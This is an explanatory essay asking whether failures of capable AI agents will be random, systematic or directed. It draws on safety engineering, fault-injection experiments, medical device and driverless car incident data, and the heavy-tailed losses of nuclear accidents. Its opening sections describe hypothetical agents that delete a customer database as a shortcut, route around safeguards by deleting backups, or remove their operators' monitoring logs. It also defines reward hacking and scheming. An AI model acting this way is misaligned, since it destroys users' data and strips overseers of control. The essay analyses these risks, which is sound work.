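# Whether failures of capable AI systems are likely to be random or directed

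## What random and directed failure mean

An AI system fails when it does something that its makers and users did not intend and would not accept. Researchers disagree about what the failures of very capable systems will look like. Some expect slips and breakdowns like those of other machines, while others expect the systems to pursue goals that nobody chose. The question matters most for AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. An agent can act on a mistake or a goal without going through a person.

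Suppose an operator tells such an agent to free 300 gigabytes on a server that is nearly full. An hour later, the server has plenty of free space, but the customer database has been deleted. The log shows a single deletion command. At least three different sequences of events could have led to that command.

Perhaps the agent wrote the wrong path by chance. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next fragment of text and then drawing one. On this run, an unlikely draw turned the path of a temporary folder into the path of the database. The operator restores a backup and repeats the instruction two hundred times on a test copy, and the database survives every time. This is a *random failure*, which varies by chance from one run to the next and serves no goal, though here the deletion happened to free space.

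Suppose instead that the database sat in a folder called "cust_tmp", a name an engineer gave it years ago as a stopgap. The agent treats any folder with "tmp" in its name as scratch space, so it deletes this one in all two hundred test runs. This is a *systematic failure*. A fixed flaw makes it recur whenever the same conditions do, and it serves no end. The agent was trying to free space, but it deleted the customer data only because it misread the folder's name. If the folder is labeled correctly, the agent deletes other files instead, even if they free less space.

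In the remaining history, the agent sorts the folders by size, correctly identifies the largest as the live customer database, and deletes it because this meets the target with one command, whereas clearing caches would take forty. Renaming the folder would not change the outcome. This is a *directed failure*, in which the system selects its actions because they bring about some unintended end, or because they reach an assigned end by unacceptable means.

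How often the deletion happens does not determine whether the failure is random or directed. An agent whose output depends on chance might take the destructive shortcut in three runs out of two hundred, and the failure in those three runs would still be directed.

### Where the categories come from

Engineers in functional safety, which deals with equipment that can hurt people if it malfunctions, distinguished random from systematic failure long before anyone worried about AI agents. The field's basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, quoted the definitions in the standard's 2010 edition. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from some degradation of the hardware. Engineers cannot predict when a given part will fail,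 but they can predict the rate of failure across many parts with reasonable accuracy.

A systematic failure, by contrast, is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar will remove it. Replacing the broken unit with an identical one usually leaves the cause in place. The standard's notes add two properties that are important for AI: anyone can trigger a systematic failure at will by simulating its cause, and nobody can accurately estimate the rate of such failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to foresee.

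Software does not wear out, so under this scheme every software fault is systematic. As programmable systems spread, safety engineers shifted their attention from broken hardware to mistakes in design and development, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), its edition of an international technical report. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that methods that start from the measured failure rates of components will therefore not uncover the design problems that make AI systems fail.

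Khlaaf's example of a systematic software failure is a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same moment. To a user, a race condition looks like bad luck because it causes failures only now and then, for no visible reason, though the flaw is in the code all along. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the standard's statistics, explains that if software fails on some input, it will always fail on that input, but the inputs may arrive at random, in which case the failures do too. If a vendor's disk agent misreads "tmp" folders, that one fixed flaw would produce lost databases scattered across the vendor's customers, perhaps at a fairly steady rate.

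Machine learning fits the scheme awkwardly. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021), a survey of medical applications, noted that the standard's general assumption would make all faults of a learned system systematic, but that the standard did not explicitly address such systems. The survey counted biased datasets and fragile models as systematic errors, like ordinary bugs. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argued instead that AI software behaves probabilistically, so it contributes dangerous random failures of its own and should use up part of the allowance that engineers set aside for them.

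Both positions describe part of how language models fail. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so a flaw in them is as permanent as a software bug, but the model also draws each text fragment partly by chance. "Random failure" therefore has to cover more here than in IEC 61508, where it refers only to hardware. The standard's treatment of AI is still being revised. Voting on a third edition of its first part closed on 13 November 2026. In the summary of changes, the IEC (2026) lists a clarification of how AI fits within the standard's scope, with the related requirements limited to hazard and risk analysis.

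The engineering scheme has no separate category for directed failure. It classes every failure not caused by broken hardware as systematic, so an agent that deletes a database as a shortcut is grouped with an agent that misreads a folder name. Some AI researchers also group these two cases together. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) asked whether extremely capable models will fail by pursuing goals we do not intend or by being a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal. It measured this by splitting a model's error into bias, roughly the part that stays the same in every run, and variance, roughly the part that changes. A fixed, pointless mistake therefore counts as bias, as a wrong goal does. Dividing failures only into random and directed leaves out systematic failure, the class to which safety engineers assign all ordinary software faults.

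### What counts as a goal

People easily go from discussing a machine's ends to discussing its wishes, so "goal" needs a definition that can be checked. A system has a goal in a given setting if, when one way of reaching an outcome is blocked, it would switch to another and still reach that outcome. This doesn't require the system to be conscious or to have desires. Researchers have also proposed formal measures of goal-directedness, but this definition is enough to classify the disk cases.

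If the operator makes the database read-only and attaches a notice that it holds live customer data, the agent that garbled a path gets an error message and very probably writes the path correctly on its next attempt. The agent that mistook the folder for scratch space now knows what the folder contains, and clears the caches instead. The agent that chose the database because deleting it was the fastest way to free 300 gigabytes looks for another fast way, such as changing the file permissions or deleting the backups.

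Having a goal in this sense is a matter of degree. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees when someone opens a window, but only by running the heating longer. An agent that can get round a dozen unfamiliar obstacles fits the definition far more fully. The definition also depends on ability as well as direction. A system may choose its actions to achieve an end and still lack the skill to find a second route, so getting round an obstacle is stronger evidence that a system has a goal than giving up at the first one is evidence that it lacks one.

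Directed failures also differ in where the goal comes from and how long it lasts. The agent that deletes the database as a shortcut may have no goal beyond its assigned task. The operator gave it that goal and would object only to the means, and the deletions would stop if the task were withdrawn. Another agent might remove the logs its operators use to check on it, whether its task is to free disk space, tidy code or schedule a backup. None of these tasks gave it that goal, which persists from one task to the next. Both failures are directed, but evidence that an agent takes forbidden shortcuts does not by itself show that it has a lasting goal of its own.

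*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief built around invented scenarios, describes a shortcut failure. The managers of a chip factory instruct their control software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software issues commands that overheat and wreck six lithography machines, each worth over $100 million, and the company goes bankrupt. This could happen without the software having any goal beyond the one it was given.

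Three terms for forms of directed failure recur in the literature. *Reward hacking* is getting a high score by means that the score's designers did not intend. Arnold and Toner mention a boat in a video game that learned to set itself on fire because doing so earned points. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training was meant to teach. *Scheming* is covertly pursuing a goal that the system's developers or users do not share. A system can hack a reward without having any goal beyond its assigned score, but it has little reason to hide a goal unless that goal conflicts with what the people around it want.

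Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, group all three under misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals different from human intentions. They distinguish this from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the system to do harm. Misuse is not a failure in the sense used here if the system does what its user wants. Other harms may not be failures either. Khlaaf rightly insists that a system can hurt people while fully meeting its specification, which is why safety engineers do not equate "safe" with "working as intended".

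### Why the cause matters

If ten thousand companies each run the disk agent once a day, and every run has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of garbling the path, about ten databases disappear each day, and a day with more than twenty losses is very rare. Suppose instead that the agent never garbles a path but does misread "tmp" folders, and that on one day in a thousand a routine update puts such a folder name on every server. The long-run average is still ten losses a day, but they come ten thousand at a time, and there may be no spare staff or backup capacity anywhere to deal with them.

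In one of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, a maker of driverless taxis sends every vehicle an update that makes it brake for human faces, just as city buses begin to carry a singer's portrait on their sides. The taxis brake for the portraits, and thousands of collisions follow. Copies of a model that share a goal could also fail together, since the same opportunity would prompt the same choice in each.

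The right remedy also depends on the cause. Repetition is an easy and very effective remedy for chance errors. For example, three runs can each propose a command, and the system can carry out only a command that at least two of them agree on. If each run goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that two or more go wrong is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is about three in a million when *p* is one in a thousand. Hägele and colleagues observe that resampling often fixes the failures of current models. Resampling doesn't fix the misread folder, because all three runs agree on the wrong answer.

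The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is the classic demonstration. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which track a launcher's attitude and movement. One was active and the other was a backup, and both had the same hardware and software. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the software hit an error while converting a number from one format to another. The engineers had left that conversion unprotected because they reasoned wrongly about how large the number could get. The calculation was part of an alignment function kept from Ariane 4 to meet a requirement that did not apply to Ariane 5.

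The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. That rule is sensible if one unit has broken and a working backup is available. Here both units shut down at almost the same time, and the rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The Board blamed a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures" and pointed out that the rule had switched off two healthy units. Investigators later reproduced the failure in simulation, as expected from the definition of a systematic failure.

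Redundancy can still help against fixed flaws if the copies differ. The technical report reissued by the Bureau of Indian Standards suggests using AI components from different teams, with different training data and separate labelling rules. It also recommends simulation to show that redundant networks do not fail from a common cause. Finding and removing the flaw is a more direct solution.

Directed failure calls for a different remedy. A lock on the database stops an agent that misread a folder name, but an agent seeking a shortcut turns to the backups instead. Safeguards therefore have to close every route the system can find, and a more capable system finds more of them. The alternative is to change the instructions or the training so that the system no longer selects that end or no longer accepts those means. Directed failure could also differ from random failure in severity (the harm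 one incident does, measured in deaths, money or on a rated scale), because a system with a goal may try again after somebody blocks it.

There are three competing views about how AI systems fail. The first is that most malfunctions do little harm, because a broken system usually stops or produces something useless. The second, which Hägele and colleagues favour, is that capable AI will mostly fail incoherently, in ways that resemble industrial accidents. The third is that capable AI will fail by competently pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

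## The case that most malfunctions do little harm

People who expect most AI malfunctions to be harmless compare them to breakdowns in ordinary machines. A car with a dead fuel pump stays in the driveway, and it can't hurt anyone on the road without a working engine and enough control to get there. Similarly, a program can empty the wrong bank account only if it can still log in, find an account and complete a transfer, and a random disturbance large enough to change what the program does will probably also break one of those steps. On this view, very few of the ways to disturb a complex system leave it both working and harmful.

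When the disk-cleaning agent garbles a path, for example, the random misspelling almost always matches no existing folder, so the command returns an error and the agent tries again. The misspelling is extremely unlikely to point to the customer database.

Designers improve these odds by making systems *fail-safe*, so that a fault puts the system into a state where it can do no damage. A train's air brakes, for example, engage if the pipe feeding them leaks. Programmers add checks that halt a program when a number falls outside its expected range. If designers do this well, a fault that would have done harm stops the system instead.

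### Evidence from flipped bits

Computer engineers test how systems respond to random disturbances by deliberately putting a fault into a running system and recording what follows, a method called *fault injection*. Usually they flip a single bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, as a stray particle can do in a real chip. They call the fault *masked* if the program still produces the right result. In *Characterizing the Effects of Transient Faults on a High-Performance Processor Pipeline*, Wang, Quek and colleagues (2004) found that fewer than 15% of single-bit corruptions in a detailed model of a processor led to errors visible to software.

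In *Understanding the Propagation of Hard Errors to Software* (2008), Li, Ramachandran and colleagues followed such faults to the end of the program. They simulated a processor running ten standard test programs on a full operating system, and flipped one bit in each of 6,400 runs, across eight parts of the chip. About 96% of the flips were masked. Most of the others caused a crash, a hang or some other obvious symptom. The program finished normally with the wrong output in only 0.1% of runs, or about six.

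Cook and Zilles (2008), in *A Characterization of Instruction-level Error Derating and its Implications for Error Detection*, explain how a program can compute with a wrong value and still get the right result. Suppose a program checks whether 16 equals 32. A flipped bit turns the 16 into 1,040, but 1,040 doesn't equal 32 either, so the program carries on as before. In other cases an instruction uses only the last few bits of a number, so a flip in the other bits has no effect. Cook and Zilles flipped bits only in instructions the program was executing and in the values those instructions handled, where masking is harder. Of these faults, 35.9% had no effect, and 22.6% caused the kind of error that crashes a program. They counted most of the rest as failures as soon as the program departed from its normal course, whether or not its final output would have been wrong.

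Permanent faults, such as a bit stuck at 0, are harder to mask because every instruction that uses the broken part runs into them. Li and colleagues injected 12,800 of these faults. In seven of the eight parts of the chip, 95% of the unmasked faults soon produced an obvious symptom, and only 0.8% of all injected faults ended in silently wrong output. The exception was the floating-point unit, which does arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts, where 10% ended in silently wrong output. Programs crash mainly when a fault corrupts a memory address or the choice of the next instruction, and floating-point results seldom affect either.

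That exception matters for AI because language models consist almost entirely of floating-point arithmetic. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per trial in three small language models answering 13 sets of test questions. Accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5.01 points on mathematics and coding. The early and middle layers absorbed most disturbances, while flips in the last three or four layers did more damage because little computation remained to correct them. Language models therefore mask faults fairly well, but users can rely on a crash to protect them from the remaining faults much less than they can with conventional software. A model can pick option B instead of option C without any error message, and one of the three sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a flip and went on writing.

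Heavier damage can stop a language model from working at all. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials in which experimenters flipped about three in every 10,000 bits of a very small model's stored parameters. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) ruined it. In the worst trial, the model was about as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 6,442 equally likely options. A model in that condition produces gibberish, so it is unlikely to carry out anything dangerous.

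Tests of self-driving software show a limit of the argument. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) injected faults into two industrial driving systems, from NVIDIA and Baidu. Several weeks of random injection turned up no fault that endangered safety. A program that searched for the combinations of fault and traffic situation likely to do the most damage then found 561 dangerous faults in under four hours. Many harmful faults existed, but random injection was very unlikely to find one. The mechanism therefore protects people from disturbances that occur without regard to their effects. It protects them much less when something selects actions for their effects, as an attacker does, or as an AI system does in a directed failure.

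Systematic failures also differ from random bit flips because developers test software before release. A bug that crashes the program on the first day is the easiest kind to find and fix, so the flaws that reach users are disproportionately those that let the program keep running. The bit-flip experiments best support the view that most malfunctions do little harm when the failures are random. They provide rather little evidence about how much harm a systematic flaw will do.

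### Medical devices

Records of real incidents include systematic failures too, and at first sight they also support the view that most malfunctions do little harm. *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2013) covers recalls logged by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2006 to 2011. In a recall, a company corrects a product or takes it off the market. Of 5,294 recalls, 1,210 involved a failure of software, circuits, sensors, batteries or other computer parts. The FDA assigns each recall to a class.

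| FDA class | What using the device could cause | Share of the 1,210 recalls |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable chance of serious harm or death | 3.5% |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | 90.5% |
| III | Harm is unlikely | 6.0% |

If only class I recalls count as serious, 96.5% of these failures were fairly minor. Alemzadeh and colleagues grouped class II with class I and concluded that around 94% carried a medium or high risk to patients. Both conclusions are possible because class II is so broad. It included a faulty circuit board that could have sent fluid at 90°C into a patient's uterus, and an X-ray system that locked up, with one patient death reported. The researchers used the manufacturers' own descriptions to judge 155 of the class II recalls safety-critical, which raises the serious share from 3.5% to 16.3%.

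The classes also rate the harm a device could do, which may be very different from the harm it did. In *Software Quality Lessons from Medical Device Failure Data*, Wallace and Kuhn (1999) analysed 342 software failures behind earlier recalls, none of which had killed or seriously injured anyone. But manufacturers had caught some of them during final testing or installation, and Wallace and Kuhn lacked the information to estimate what would have happened if the devices had stayed in use. Anyone who rates the severity of AI incidents must also choose between rating possible harm and actual harm.

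The recalls weaken one part of the view, the idea that a stopped machine is safe. Of the 42 class I recalls, 18 were for interrupted or failed treatment, such as a defibrillator that delivered its shock late or not at all. Another 12 were in a group made up mostly of devices that froze or would not start. A stopped machine is safe only if the people or systems relying on it can do without it for a while. Patients on ventilators can't, and Ariane 5 couldn't do without its guidance units, which shut down as their designers had specified.

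Surgical robots are a better case for fail-safe design because a surgeon is standing by. If the robot detects a fault it cannot recover from on its own, it halts, and the surgical team either restarts it or finishes the operation another way. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) found 536 reports of such system errors in an FDA database covering 2000 to 2013. In 330 of them the team switched to another technique, and in 133 they postponed the operation. Reporters filed only 23 as injuries and one as a death.

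Of the 10,624 reports in the robotic surgery study, 75.9% were malfunctions with no injury recorded, 13.1% were injuries, 1.4% were deaths, and the rest had no clear type. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a recent review, still treats this as the most comprehensive set of adverse event data in the field. The figures seem to strongly support the view that most malfunctions are harmless, but they depend heavily on who reports what.

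In the database, 160 reports filed as "Malfunction" or "Other" actually described an injured patient. The database also contained far too few malfunctions. It implied a rate of 0.46% per operation, while hospitals' own studies averaged about 3%. If the missing reports were mostly trivial, the true share of harmless malfunctions is higher than 75.9%. But injuries were probably missing too, since reported injuries and deaths came to 0.08% of operations, while the lowest complication rate in earlier studies was 2%. These two figures are not strictly comparable, because many complications come from the surgery rather than the robot, and it is hard to say which way the gaps bias the result.

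Reporting habits can also change how severe failures appear, even when the harm to patients stays the same. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted about 550 reports per 100,000 robotic operations a year on average from 2004 to 2011, and about 1,000 in 2013. Injuries and deaths stayed near 83 per 100,000 from 2007. The manufacturer had changed its reporting practices in 2012, and the press and the FDA had raised concerns about robotic surgery in early 2013. The additional reports of minor trouble made the average reported failure look milder.

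Reporters attributed half of the deaths before 2013 to the inherent risks of surgery, so 1.4% is not the proportion of robot malfunctions that kill. Injuries were more strongly linked to device malfunctions, which were involved in 62% of the injury cases reviewed.

The harmless share also varies widely with what the device does. In their earlier study of recalls, Alemzadeh and colleagues looked up computer-related incident reports for ten types of device with safety-critical recalls, including pacemakers, defibrillators and infusion pumps. They found 18,937 malfunctions, 18,241 injuries and 398 deaths, so about half of the reports involved harm to a patient. They had picked these devices because failure was dangerous. Malfunctions do little harm when little depends on the machine, so a low rate of harm in one use may not hold in another.

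### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest of these examples to AI agents, since they act in the world using learned software. Since June 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, including many too minor for a police report. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, assembled 2,450 of these crashes from 2021 to 2026. Only 13.0% involved an airbag deployment or at least a suspected minor injury. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), which tries to predict injuries in such crashes, likewise reports that severe injuries are a very small fraction of the total.

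However, the 13.0% depends on the definition of a severe crash. If crashes in which a vehicle needs a tow also count as severe, the share rises to 42.9%. Jang thinks the lower figure is the better guide, because operators tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage. In 791 crashes, only the automated car was towed, though in most crashes it was stationary when someone else hit it.

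Many of the crashes in this record resulted from other people's driving. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, reviewed 1,493 crashes for the regulator. With the automated system engaged, the car was standing still in about 60% of them. In 97% of the rear-end crashes, the other vehicle ran into the automated one. Some of the reported events were barely crashes. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, quotes one report about a car that touched a chain hanging across a parking lot and another about a passenger who opened a door into the path of an SUV. A low injury rate among such events is weak evidence about how dangerous the software's mistakes are.

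Injuries are also rarer because many driverless cars are empty when they crash. Nobody was aboard in 52.1% of the driverless crashes Jang collected. Jang compared 167 of the driverless crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers. Someone was hurt in 65.6% of the human drivers' crashes, 43.8% of the driverless crashes with a person in the driverless car, and 13.8% of those without. Differences in occupancy explained about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between the two groups.

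Mandatory reporting also has gaps. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that early reports can be incomplete or unverified, that several may describe the same crash, and that crash counts don't measure risk unless one knows how much the cars drove. Companies can miss even fatal crashes. In comments to the regulator, Consumer Reports (2026) described two involving Ford's BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system covered by the same order. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators contacted it a month after the crash. Companies have to report only crashes they have notice of, so the missing cases are not all minor.

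### Heinrich's triangle

Safety managers have expected minor incidents to outnumber serious ones since Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 (91%) caused no injury, 29 caused minor injuries and one caused a major injury. Managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

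The triangle's second claim is that minor and major accidents have the same causes, so reducing the minor ones will also prevent major ones. A stream of harmless malfunctions is a warning only if this claim is true. If it is false, the malfunctions are little evidence either way about the chance of a disaster, and a company could spend years removing small faults without making a disaster less likely.

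Later critics could not find the case files behind Heinrich's ratio, and tests of the second claim have given mixed results. *Accidents and Fatal Accidents: Some Paradoxes* (Saloniemi and Oksanen, 1998) found that fatal and non-fatal accident rates in Finnish construction moved in opposite directions over time. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) studied more than 25,000 US mining establishments and found that those with higher numbers of less serious injuries were also more likely to have a death. Both results can be right, because a badly run mine may have more accidents of every kind than a well-run one, while an industry as a whole may get better at preventing sprains and cuts but not the collapses and falls that kill people.

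The ratio also differs between kinds of failure. In the robotic surgery reports, 17% of the cases of electrical arcing or damaged instrument tips were recorded as injuries, compared with 4% of the system errors that halted the robot. Minor incidents are most useful for predicting serious ones of the same kind. A chatbot's maker would learn very little from a thousand harmless software crashes about whether the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

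Even if Heinrich's ratio were exact, it would describe how many accidents occur, not how much harm they do in total. Suppose each minor injury causes one lost day of work and the major injury causes 300. The 330 accidents then cause 329 lost days, and one accident causes 91% of them. The imbalance is greater still when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very rare events can account for most of the total.

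Counting recalls also hides differences in their size. Software faults accounted for 64.3% of the computer-related recalls that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied, but only 19.2% of the recalled devices. Hardware, battery and input/output faults caused far fewer recalls but accounted for 57.3% of the devices. Each recall covered almost 10,000 devices on average, but appears in the table of severity classes as a single failure.

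## What accident records show about the worst cases

Heinrich's triangle has only three levels, so it cannot show how much worse the worst accident is than an ordinary one. Statisticians use a *survival curve* for this, which gives the proportion of recorded incidents that cost at least a given amount. If all 1,000 recorded incidents cost at least $1 million and 200 of them cost at least $10 million, the curve is at 100% for $1 million and 20% for $10 million.

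The far end of the curve, its tail, describes the worst cases. In a thin tail, adding a fixed amount to the loss divides the probability by a fixed number. Suppose half of all incidents cost more than $10 million, a quarter more than $20 million and an eighth more than $30 million. About one in a thousand then costs more than $100 million, and a billion-dollar loss is so improbable that nobody would ever see one. In a *power law*, a common model of a heavy tail, multiplying the loss by a fixed number divides the probability by a fixed number:

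Pr(loss ≥ S) = C/S^μ

The constant C fits the curve to the smallest loss on record. The tail exponent μ sets how fast the curve falls. If μ is 0.7, a tenfold larger loss is 10^0.7 times less likely, or about a fifth as likely. Half of all incidents cost less than 2^(1/0.7) times the smallest recorded loss, which is only about 2.7 times. If the smallest loss is $1 million, a thousand incidents should divide up roughly like this:

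| Loss per incident | Expected number of incidents | Expected combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | 800 | $2.3 billion |
| $10 million to $100 million | 160 | $4.6 billion |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 32 | $9.2 billion |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 6.4 | $18 billion |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 1.3 | $37 billion |

Each row has a fifth as many incidents as the row above, but each incident costs about ten times as much, so the combined loss doubles. The 800 smallest incidents account for about 3% of the total loss, and the seven or eight that cost more than $1 billion account for about 77%. Most malfunctions can therefore do little harm even when malfunctions do a great deal of harm in total.

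The formula sets no upper limit on losses, so the table could continue past $100 billion. Further rows would keep doubling, so the theoretical average loss is infinite, as it is for any μ of 1 or less. Real losses have some limit, but the average then depends mostly on what that limit is, and past incidents may provide very little evidence about it.

### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear power is a good test of these ideas because engineers had published predictions of how large the losses would be. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2013) compared those predictions with 99 events at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009 that each killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage. The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool had collected the events from archives, newspapers and press wires. The losses followed a power law with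 μ = 0.7 ± 0.1 and showed no sign of an upper limit.

The predictions came from *probabilistic safety assessment*, in which engineers list the events that could start an accident, map the sequences of failures that could follow, and estimate a probability for each. The predicted curve from the 1970s dropped steeply for losses above $1 billion, but losses of that size had been about a hundred times more frequent than it implied.

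Counts of the worst accidents support the same conclusion, though the numbers are tiny. In even the more pessimistic assessments, the chance of damage to a reactor's core was about one in 10,000 per reactor per year. That implies roughly one such accident over the 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years the industry had accumulated. Three to five had occurred, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one accident or three. The assessments also implied about 0.1 large releases of radioactivity, but two to four had occurred.

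Incidents became rarer after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Sornette and colleagues put the fall at roughly 70%, although the yearly rates in their chart, 3.6 before and slightly more than 2 after, imply about 40%. They detected no change in the tail. If that is right, disasters became rarer only because incidents did, and each incident was as likely as before to turn into a disaster. They concluded that the industry had learned to prevent incidents but had not become much better at containing them. However, with 99 events split across three periods, the test could have missed a sizeable change in the tail.

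A larger dataset did show a change, but earlier. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 events and analysed those that cost at least $20 million. Before 1980, the median loss was $283 million and the tail of the loss distribution was thin. From 1980, soon after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, the median was $77 million, but the tail was much heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55. They found no further change after Chernobyl.

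They suggest that the new safety measures reduced moderate accidents but not extreme ones. They also think the industry began to report more small events, which would have lowered the median without making any plant safer. If the first explanation is right, AI developers could likewise remove most of the failures they see and still face the same catastrophes.

Fukushima made up nearly 60% of the total damage in the dataset. The estimated average loss also depends heavily on how bad the worst possible accident is assumed to be. Wheatley and colleagues put the expected loss at about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can be worse than Fukushima, and at about $5.5 billion if one could be ten times worse.

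They also looked for "dragon kings", accidents too large to fit even the power law. On a logarithmic scale of radioactivity released, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 Soviet accident at Kyshtym all score between 7 and 8, and no other event scores above 5. These four releases were therefore at least a hundred times larger than any other. A model with a separate group for the largest releases fitted better than a single distribution (p = 0.04). If all the releases came from a single distribution, an improvement this large would occur only about 4% of the time.

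That is suggestive, but the test used only 15 events. The scale also measures radioactivity rather than harm. It ranks Three Mile Island alongside Chernobyl, although Sornette and colleagues had left Three Mile Island out of their count of large releases because little radioactivity escaped. The same kind of test on monetary losses gave a p-value of about 0.1, which most statisticians would consider too weak as evidence to rely on. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) later reported a power law with a separate group of extreme events among accident precursors, which are near misses that could have become accidents.

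### How far to trust the nuclear figures

Sornette is an author of all three of these studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, Hofert and Wüthrich (2013) made separate fits to an updated version of Sovacool's list and got exponents from 0.56 to 0.79, all below 1, depending on the method and on how many of the smaller losses they included. But the estimate of 0.79 uses only the 19 largest losses and has a standard error of 0.19, so it is quite possible that the true exponent is slightly above 1, which would make the average loss finite.

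Sornette and colleagues discarded losses below $20 million because the reporting of these "seems rather arbitrary". More than half of the small losses came from the United States, and one typical entry was a maintenance worker who fell through an unmarked manhole. Every reported accident in Asia was in India or Japan. The International Atomic Energy Agency had no public list of accidents to check against, so Rose and Sweeting (2016) also had to use Sovacool's data and a newspaper's compilation. Sornette and colleagues warned that Sovacool's database was not reliable enough to support policy recommendations.

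Researchers can reduce the effect of missing small events by fitting the tail above a threshold, but errors in the largest losses are harder to avoid. The 2015 analysis implies that Chernobyl cost a little under $30 billion. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, put the cost at $213 billion to $356 billion. They drew on official sources for more than 90% of their events and described their database as much higher in quality than Sovacool's. The journal version of the earlier analysis, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), had already given Chernobyl far more weight, with Chernobyl and Fukushima together costing nearly five times as much as the 173 other events combined.

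The broad pattern held after these revisions. In the 2018 database, Chernobyl, Fukushima and Three Mile Island account for about 80% of the cost of 870 civilian events. Much of that cost depends on what counts as damage. Three Mile Island did $5 billion to $10 billion of damage on site and about $0.1 billion to the public. Most of its estimated total cost of $110 billion to $225 billion paid for safety improvements that regulators then required at other plants, and these improvements presumably prevented some later accidents.

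An accident's cost can also be a poor guide to its danger. A 2007 earthquake shut down the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Japan and led to losses of $12.6 billion to $16.1 billion, yet the event rates 0 on the seven-level international scale of nuclear events. A 1999 accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers and rates 4, but cost only $200 million to $300 million. The tail exponent for financial losses may therefore differ from the one for deaths.

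The hundredfold gap between prediction and experience has probably narrowed, too. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) used near misses, known as precursors, to estimate how often core damage would occur in American reactors. The estimate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island and now roughly matches what safety assessments predict. Rose and Sweeting instead counted actual core melts worldwide and found little or no learning from past accidents. Near misses are more common than core melts, which makes a trend easier to detect, but using them requires a model of how each could have got worse. About 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010 followed sequences that the regulator's models did not include.

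### How small accidents grow into large ones

Sornette and colleagues offer a simple model of why losses might follow a power law, in which an accident breaks through one safety barrier after another. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama illustrates this. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to a seal. The fire spread along a wall, burned for seven hours and disabled safety systems on two reactors, which stayed shut for 18 months. Regulators then required changes across the industry. The 2018 cost database lists the total cost as $32 billion to $54 billion, nearly all of it from those changes.

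In the model, an initial event does damage S₀. The accident then continues to another stage with probability β, and otherwise stops. The first further stage adds damage ΛS₀, the second adds Λ²S₀, and so on, so Λ is the factor by which the damage grows from one stage to the next. The chance of getting through at least n stages is βⁿ. If Λ is greater than 1, the damage those stages add comes to

S = K(Λⁿ − 1), where K = S₀Λ/(Λ − 1).

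To find the survival curve, one asks how many stages it takes to reach a loss of S. Rearranging gives Λⁿ = 1 + S/K, so n = ln(1 + S/K)/ln Λ. Putting this n into βⁿ gives

Pr(loss ≥ S) = (1 + S/K)^(−μ), with μ = −ln β / ln Λ.

When S is much larger than K, the 1 hardly matters and the formula is approximately C/S^μ. Each further stage multiplies the probability by β and the damage by about Λ, which is the relationship between size and probability that defines a power law.

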